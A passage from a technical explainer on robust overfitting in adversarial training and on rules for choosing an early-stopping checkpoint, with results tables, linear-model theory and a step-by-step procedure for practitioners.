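| Method | Under attack, stopped early | Under attack, end | Clean, stopped early | Clean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.5 | 57.7 | 18.4 | 15.3 |
| Weight averaging | 50.1 | 56.2 | 16.5 | 15.1 |
| Weight averaging and distillation | 50.2 | 50.6 | 15.9 | 15.5 |
| Weight perturbation | 49.9 | 50.2 | 18.9 | 19.4 |
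| ReBAT | 48.9 | 48.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |

Weight averaging alone improves the best checkpoint but doesn't prevent overfitting, because the average eventually deteriorates along with the network. With any of the last three methods, stopping early changes error under attack by less than half a point. With ReBAT, it changes clean error just as little, so there is no longer a meaningful gap between t_adv and t_std.

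With ReBAT, longer training can even help. When Wang and colleagues added CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, and trained for 500 epochs instead of 200, error under attack fell from 49.8% to 48.7%. But on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset derived from ImageNet, ReBAT's error still rose by about 0.8 points between the chosen checkpoint and the end of training. Weight averaging with CutMix had a rise of 1.5 points on a larger network trained on CIFAR-10.

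These methods can also increase clean error, which the comparison with early stopping can hide. Plain adversarial training run to the end has a clean error of 15.3%, compared with 18.1% for ReBAT. ReBAT is the better of the two only if more than about 24% of inputs come from an attacker. Weight averaging with distillation comes close to combining plain training's low clean error with ReBAT's low error under attack, with a clean error of 15.5% and an error under attack of 50.6% at the end of training.

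### When standard training is the more robust choice

Adversarial training can also do harm that early stopping doesn't repair. In the earlier Waterbirds experiment with 20 training images, error under attack was 4.4 points higher after adversarial training than after standard training, even though both were stopped early. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* attributes this to the combination of very little data and an attack aimed directly at the object the network has to recognise. In this experiment, the attacker could darken or brighten the bird but not the background.

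A linear classifier trained on 50 examples with 1,000 features shows the mechanism. The first feature is 6 in one class and −6 in the other, and the rest are noise with variance 1. The attacker can change the first feature by up to 4.5, too little to flip its sign, so a classifier that used only this feature would make no errors even under attack.

In standard training, the signal has an apparent size of 6, and the classifier relies on it heavily. The classifier also gives some weight to the noise features, because they happen to separate such a small training set, but its error under attack is only about 2%. Adversarial training reduces the apparent signal to 1.5, while the noise features appear as useful as before. The classifier therefore shifts weight towards the noise features, and its error under attack rises to about 30%. The paper proves that in this type of problem, with fewer examples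 than noise features, a stronger training attack always leads to a higher error under attack at convergence.

Stopping early wouldn't help much in the linear example. When the weights are still tiny, every training example contributes equally to the gradient, and gradient flow already gives the first feature and the noise nearly the same relative weights as at the end. The adversarially trained classifier therefore starts out in a bad direction. A deep network might not behave this way, but the Waterbirds result is consistent with the same behavior.

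The experiment is small and covers narrow conditions. The network had already learned to recognise objects from ImageNet, so it needed few bird images to become accurate, and adversarial training raised its clean error by more than it reduced its sensitivity to changes in lighting. With about 200 or more training images, adversarial training gave the lower error under attack. When the attack blurred the bird instead, 50 images were enough. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, with an attack that covers a 2×2 patch, adversarial training was again worse with few examples and better with many.

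The usual attacks on images spread small changes over every pixel and don't remove much of the object. The experiments on robust overfitting use these attacks and tens of thousands of training images, so neither condition for the exception holds.

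## How can the stopping point be chosen?

For a neural network, the most dependable rule is to attack held-out examples at many points in one full training run and keep the weights that do best. Linear regression allows rules that need less computation, because a formula gives the adversarial risk. Theoretical rules fix the stopping time in advance or adapt it to the data, but they apply to idealised models and often require information that practitioners don't have.

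| Rule | Information needed | Main cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack held-out data | Attack norm and radius | One attack per checkpoint | None for deep networks |
| Closed formula (linear models) | Norm, radius, noise variance | Held-out data | Exact for Gaussian inputs, apart from sampling error |
| Two-stage estimator (linear models) | Norm, radius | Estimating the true weights and the covariance | Within a factor of 1.1124 of the optimum, given enough data |
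| Time set in advance | Smoothness of the true function | None | Best possible rate, for very wide networks |
| Lepski's method | Range of smoothness, radius | About a dozen fits | Nearly the best rate, for kernel regression |

### Attacking held-out data

Rice and colleagues tested the first rule on adversarial training. They set aside 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and measured the network's error on them under a ten-step PGD attack during training. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out error had a test error of 46.9% under attack. Choosing the checkpoint on the test images, which would not be a fair evaluation, gave 46.7%.

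This loss of 0.2 percentage points is surprisingly small, since an error rate near 47% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.6 points. Checkpoints close to the minimum are probably about equally robust, so choosing a neighbour of the best one adds little error. But this was a single run with a clear minimum, and the rule may do worse in standard training, where error under attack can be flat or have several minima.

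Many practitioners save the checkpoint with the lowest clean error. In standard training, that checkpoint usually comes near the end, so they would miss an early minimum in adversarial error.

The computation needed to measure adversarial error on held-out images depends on the attack. Each attack step takes one gradient computation per image, about as much work as training on that image once. A ten-step attack on 1,000 images takes 10,000 gradient computations, compared with 49,000 for an epoch of standard training on the remaining images. Running this attack after every epoch adds about 20% to the computation for standard training. It adds only about 2% to adversarial training with the same attack, which already takes eleven gradient computations per training image. An attack with 100 steps and ten random starts takes a million gradient computations per checkpoint, about as many as 20 epochs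 of standard training.

A weaker attack that takes less compute leads to the same choice of checkpoint if it underestimates the error equally at every checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues tested one network with a slightly more effective version of PGD, its error rose from 42.3% to 43.2%. If the rise were 0.9 percentage points at every checkpoint, the choice wouldn't change.

Selecting checkpoints with a weak attack can go wrong because the gap between the errors measured with weak and strong attacks varies during training. Suppose the error under a weak attack is 30% at epoch 50 and 25% at epoch 200, while the error under a strong attack is 40% and 60%. Selecting by the weak attack would then keep the network from epoch 200, which is much less robust. This can happen in adversarial training with the single-step attack FGSM, which is prone to a separate problem called catastrophic overfitting.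 The network suddenly loses almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks such as PGD but still withstands FGSM, so anyone who selected checkpoints with FGSM could keep a network that PGD defeats nearly every time.

A sensible compromise is to attack every checkpoint with ten-step PGD, then run a much stronger attack on a shortlist. The shortlist should include late checkpoints, because masked gradients are most likely to make these checkpoints look more robust than they are.

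### Using the formula for linear models

For a linear model, the adversarial risk can be estimated without running an attack. With Gaussian inputs, the closed formula gives this risk from the attack radius r, the dual norm B of the weights, and A, the square root of the standard risk. B can be computed directly from the weights. A is harder to find because held-out labels contain noise of variance σ², so the mean squared error on them estimates A² + σ².

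Scetbon and Dohmatob prove the formula but don't turn it into a stopping rule. One way to do so is:

1. Train once and save the weights at many times.
2. Estimate σ². With more examples than features, fit ordinary least squares and divide the sum of squared residuals by the number of examples minus the number of features.
3. For each saved set of weights, compute the mean squared error on held-out examples and subtract the estimate of σ² to get A². If the result is negative, use zero.
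4. Compute B, put A and B into the formula, and keep the weights with the lowest adversarial risk.

With more features than examples, least squares usually fits every label exactly, leaving no residuals from which to estimate σ². The estimate must then come from another source, such as repeated measurements of the same input.

Ignoring the noise can lead to a bad choice of stopping point. The table below uses the earlier example with equal variances, label noise of variance 1 and a Euclidean attack of radius 0.5. We assume there is enough held-out data to measure each quantity exactly.

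| Quantity minimised | Stopping time | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial risk | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Attacked error, measured against noisy labels | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Clean error + r²B² | 1.02 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Clean error | 1.61 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

The second row shows the result of choosing the stopping point by attacking the held-out examples and comparing the outputs with their labels. This rule stops too early. Its adversarial risk is barely lower than that of ordinary early stopping, and its standard risk is more than twice as high. The rule overestimates the harm done by the attack because noise in the labels makes the typical error larger, and the attack adds more to the squared error when the error is already large.

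The method in the third row does almost as well as the one in the first and doesn't require σ². Noise adds the same amount to the clean error at every stopping time, so it doesn't change which time is best. For Gaussian inputs, adversarial risk is between 1 and 1.80 times A² + r²B². Minimising this sum therefore gives an adversarial risk at most 1.80 times the lowest on the path, apart from sampling error.

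A result by Peng and Yang extends this idea to any regression model, including a network. It uses the clean squared error against noisy labels plus the worst squared change in the model's output under attack, averaged over inputs. This sum is the squared-loss version of the objective that TRADES minimises. Peng and Yang prove that, once the noise variance σ² is subtracted from the sum, adversarial risk is between one fifth of the remainder and twice the remainder. The checkpoint with the lowest sum therefore has an adversarial risk at most ten times the lowest of any checkpoint. The factor of ten is loose, and for a network the bound also assumes that the attack finds the worst change. Still, this sum is a better quantity to track in noisy regression than the attacked error against the labels.

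### Minimising adversarial risk directly

A practitioner who can estimate the true weights w₀ and the covariance Σ of the inputs doesn't have to choose from the models on the gradient-descent path. Scetbon and Dohmatob propose a two-stage estimator that searches all linear models:

1. Estimate w₀ and Σ from the training data with any method whose error vanishes as the data grow.
2. Find the weights w that minimise A + rB, using the estimates to compute A.

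The second stage is a convex problem, so standard algorithms can solve it. The square of A + rB is between 1 and 1.1124 times the adversarial risk, and the ratio is largest when A = rB. The adversarial risk of the resulting model is therefore at most 1.1124 times the lowest possible, plus a term for the errors in the two estimates. This bound holds for every attack norm, whereas early-stopped gradient descent has a comparable guarantee only for Euclidean attacks.

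The extra term is small when the problem has a simple structure. If only 10 of 200 features matter, a suitable estimator of w₀ has a squared error of about 40σ²/n, up to a constant. Estimating Σ adds more error, which unlabelled inputs can reduce. In Scetbon and Dohmatob's simulations of this case under ℓ∞ attacks, adversarial risk fell as the training set grew. Under Euclidean attacks, their method performed about as well as an earlier estimator that Xing and colleagues designed only for those attacks.

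For an ℓ∞ attack on uncorrelated features, the second stage moves every estimated weight towards zero and sets the small ones to exactly zero. Each weight moves by up to a constant divided by the variance of its feature, and Scetbon and Dohmatob choose the constant on held-out data. A practitioner still tunes one number, but chooses from a much better family of models. In the earlier example with a million features and true weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, no stopping time gives an adversarial risk below about 1.0. With accurate estimates, the two-stage estimator keeps about 100 features and has an adversarial risk of 0.17 and a standard risk of 0.02.

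The method assumes that the true function is linear and the inputs are Gaussian, and it has no direct counterpart for deep networks.

### Setting the time in advance

For very wide networks, Hou and colleagues use the stopping time t* = n^((d+1)/(2s+d)). Computing it requires no held-out data or attack, but it does require s, the smoothness of the true function, which practitioners rarely know. With one feature (d = 1) and 1,000 examples (n = 1,000), t* is 100 for s = 1, 16 for s = 2 and 7 for s = 3. Someone who assumes s = 3 when s is actually 1 therefore stops about 14 times too early. If all constants equal 1, this raises the error from the unlearned part of the function from 0.01 to about 0.14.

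Since the formula also leaves out a constant factor, it may be more useful for scaling than for finding an exact time. With one feature and s = 2, ten times as much data multiplies t* by 2.5. A practitioner could find the best time on a small sample and use the formula to scale it for a larger one, although the best time doesn't always change this smoothly.

### Adapting to unknown smoothness

Lepski's method is a general way to tune an estimator when the smoothness of the true function is unknown. It compares fits of increasing roughness and keeps the smoothest one that agrees with all the rougher ones to within the noise. A rougher fit contains more noise but misses less of the true function. If a smooth fit differs from a rougher one by more than noise could cause, the smooth fit must be missing part of the true function.

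Suppose four fits, ordered from smooth to rough, contain noise of size 0.05, 0.07, 0.10 and 0.14. The rule allows two fits to differ by up to twice the noise in the rougher one. The first two fits differ by 0.20, which is more than the 0.14 allowed, so the rule rejects the first. The second differs from the third by 0.09 and from the fourth by 0.15. These differences are within the limits of 0.20 and 0.28, so the rule keeps the second fit.

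Hou and colleagues apply the method to penalised kernel regression, which minimises the training error plus 1/v times the squared kernel norm. A larger v gives a rougher fit, as a longer training time does. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the smallest and largest plausible values of s. The best v for the smoothest case is the first candidate, and each further candidate doubles v until the list covers the roughest case.
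2. Fit the model once for each candidate.
3. Apply Lepski's comparison and keep the smoothest fit that passes.
4. Remove from this fit all frequencies above 1/r. If the resulting function is extremely large or changes extremely fast, replace it with zero.

With one feature, 1,000 examples and s between 1 and 3, this takes 13 fits. Hou and colleagues prove that the adversarial risk is at most a constant times log⁵(n) times the best possible rate. For 1,000 examples, log⁵(n) is about 16,000, so the theorem gives little information about the risk for samples of that size.

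The comparison rule is also too lenient for small samples. The example above allowed differences of twice the noise, but the theorem allows log²(n) times the noise, which is about 48 times for 1,000 examples. In the case with 13 fits, even the two smoothest could differ by about 2.6 before the rule rejected one. If the true function and the noise are both around 1 in size, the fits will practically never differ that much, so the rule will practically always keep the smoothest one. In practice, the multiple must be much smaller, and choosing it takes judgement.

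This guarantee covers kernel regression with frequency truncation, not neural networks trained with early stopping. Training time could replace v, and saving a single training run at times 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would then provide all the fits with little computation. Hou and colleagues don't prove that this works.

The fourth step requires knowing the attack radius. This is unavoidable for rough functions, as Hou and colleagues show with an example of a function that has an infinite peak. For a class of bounded functions, Peng and Yang construct an estimator that adapts to both the smoothness and the radius, losing at most a logarithmic factor.

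Even a damaging attack doesn't always require more smoothing. In Peng and Yang's piecewise polynomial estimator, the size of each region should be proportional to the larger of the attack radius r and n^(−1/(2β+d)), where β is their measure of smoothness. With one feature, β = 2 and 1,000 examples, the second quantity is about 0.25. By the same formulas, the attack dominates the risk once r exceeds about 0.06, but the best amount of smoothing stays the same, up to a constant factor, until r exceeds about 0.25.

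### Rules without an attack or held-out data

The discrepancy principle, a classical rule for inverse problems, uses only the training error and the noise variance σ². Training stops when the mean squared training error falls to σ², because any further decrease must come from fitting noise. In practice this tends to be too early to minimize standard risk, since even a well-trained model fits some of the noise and so has a training error below σ².

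In the equal-variance example, the rule stops at t ≈ 0.80, half of t_std. Adversarial risk at r = 0.5 is then 0.63, almost exactly the minimum. This is partly luck, because the rule would stop at the same time for any attack radius. But when an attacker may be present, it is better to err by stopping too early for clean inputs than too late.

Freezing a network's shallow layers early also avoids the need for an attack, but Yang and colleagues tested it only on natural corruptions.

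### Why simple rules can choose the wrong time

Every rule that accounts for the attack depends on the attack's radius, which a practitioner may not know. The next table shows the risk in the equal-variance example for three stopping times, each of which is best for one of the three radii.

| Stopping time | No attack | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 1.21 |
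| 1.61 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 1.64 |

Stopping at 0.15 is best against the strongest attack but nearly quadruples the standard risk. The middle stopping time is within about 30% of the lowest risk in every column, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who can't rule out any of these radii. Choosing a time is harder when the attack's norm is unknown, because for a linear model with correlated features, stopping early can be better against a Euclidean attack even when training to convergence is better against an ℓ∞ attack.

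The risk can also have several minima, so the best stopping time may jump as the sample grows. *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters* calculates examples of this for standard risk. In one, the best stopping time jumps between two finite values, and most of the signal is near the direction with the 32nd-largest variance. In another, training to convergence is best for all sample sizes up to 512, but stopping early seems to become better for larger samples. Someone who tuned the stopping time on a small sample would then draw the wrong conclusion for a large one.

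The paper shows that at the best stopping time, the risk from noise grows as fast as the risk from the unlearned signal falls. This condition holds at every minimum of the risk and at every maximum between them. The paper therefore searches times across many orders of magnitude, finds all the points that satisfy the condition, and compares their risks with those of no training and of training to convergence. It leaves practical stopping rules to future work.

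When the best stopping time jumps between two minima, both have the same standard risk, so either is a good choice for clean inputs. For a linear model with Gaussian inputs under a Euclidean attack, the earlier minimum has the lower adversarial risk because its weights have a smaller norm.

Patience rules, which end training when the held-out error hasn't improved for a fixed number of checkpoints, are more vulnerable to multiple minima. In the linear example with two dips, adversarial risk reaches its first minimum at t ≈ 3.5 and doesn't fall below that level again until t ≈ 11. A patience rule would have to wait more than twice as long as the model had already trained. Setting patience as a multiple of the training time so far therefore makes sense, but even that could miss the late gains in the experiments on delayed robustness.

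The learning-rate schedule can also cause a patience rule to stop training too early. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, error under attack levels off before the first cut in the learning rate. A rule with a patience of 20 epochs could easily end training on this plateau, before the cut that produces the best network. For the same reason, a stopping epoch that works well under one schedule may not suit another.

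### A procedure for practitioners

The steps below are for a network. For linear regression with roughly Gaussian inputs, the closed formula can replace the attacks in step 4, and the two-stage estimator may make early stopping unnecessary.

1. **Specify the threat.** Write down the attack norm, a range of radii and the share of inputs likely to come from an attacker. This is a matter of judgement.
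2. **Set aside two groups of examples**, one for choosing the checkpoint and one for reporting its error. Rice and colleagues' experiment suggests that 1,000 images can be enough for choosing. The need for a second group is basic statistics, since the lowest of many noisy measurements is too optimistic.
3. **Complete the whole training schedule and save checkpoints along the way**, instead of halting at the first rise in error. Save them often in the first epochs and after each cut in the learning rate. Experiments support saving them after the cuts, while the spacing elsewhere is a judgement.
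4. **Attack the first group at every checkpoint with ten-step PGD**, then attack the best few and the last one with something much stronger. Experiments show that weak attacks can rank networks wrongly, but the size of the shortlist is a judgement. In regression with noisy labels, measure the clean error and the worst change in output separately and add them. Peng and Yang's proof supports this.
5. **Weight the clean and attacked errors by the expected share of each kind of input**, and choose the checkpoint with the lowest total. This follows from the definition of average error. If several checkpoints are practically tied, take the earliest. A proof supports this tie-break only for linear models with Gaussian inputs under Euclidean attacks, so for networks it is a judgement.
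6. **Compare the chosen checkpoint on the second group with the one that has the lowest clean error and with an adversarially trained network**, which should also have its checkpoint chosen under attack. This last comparison rests on experiments in which either kind of training could be the more robust, depending on the amount of data and the attack.
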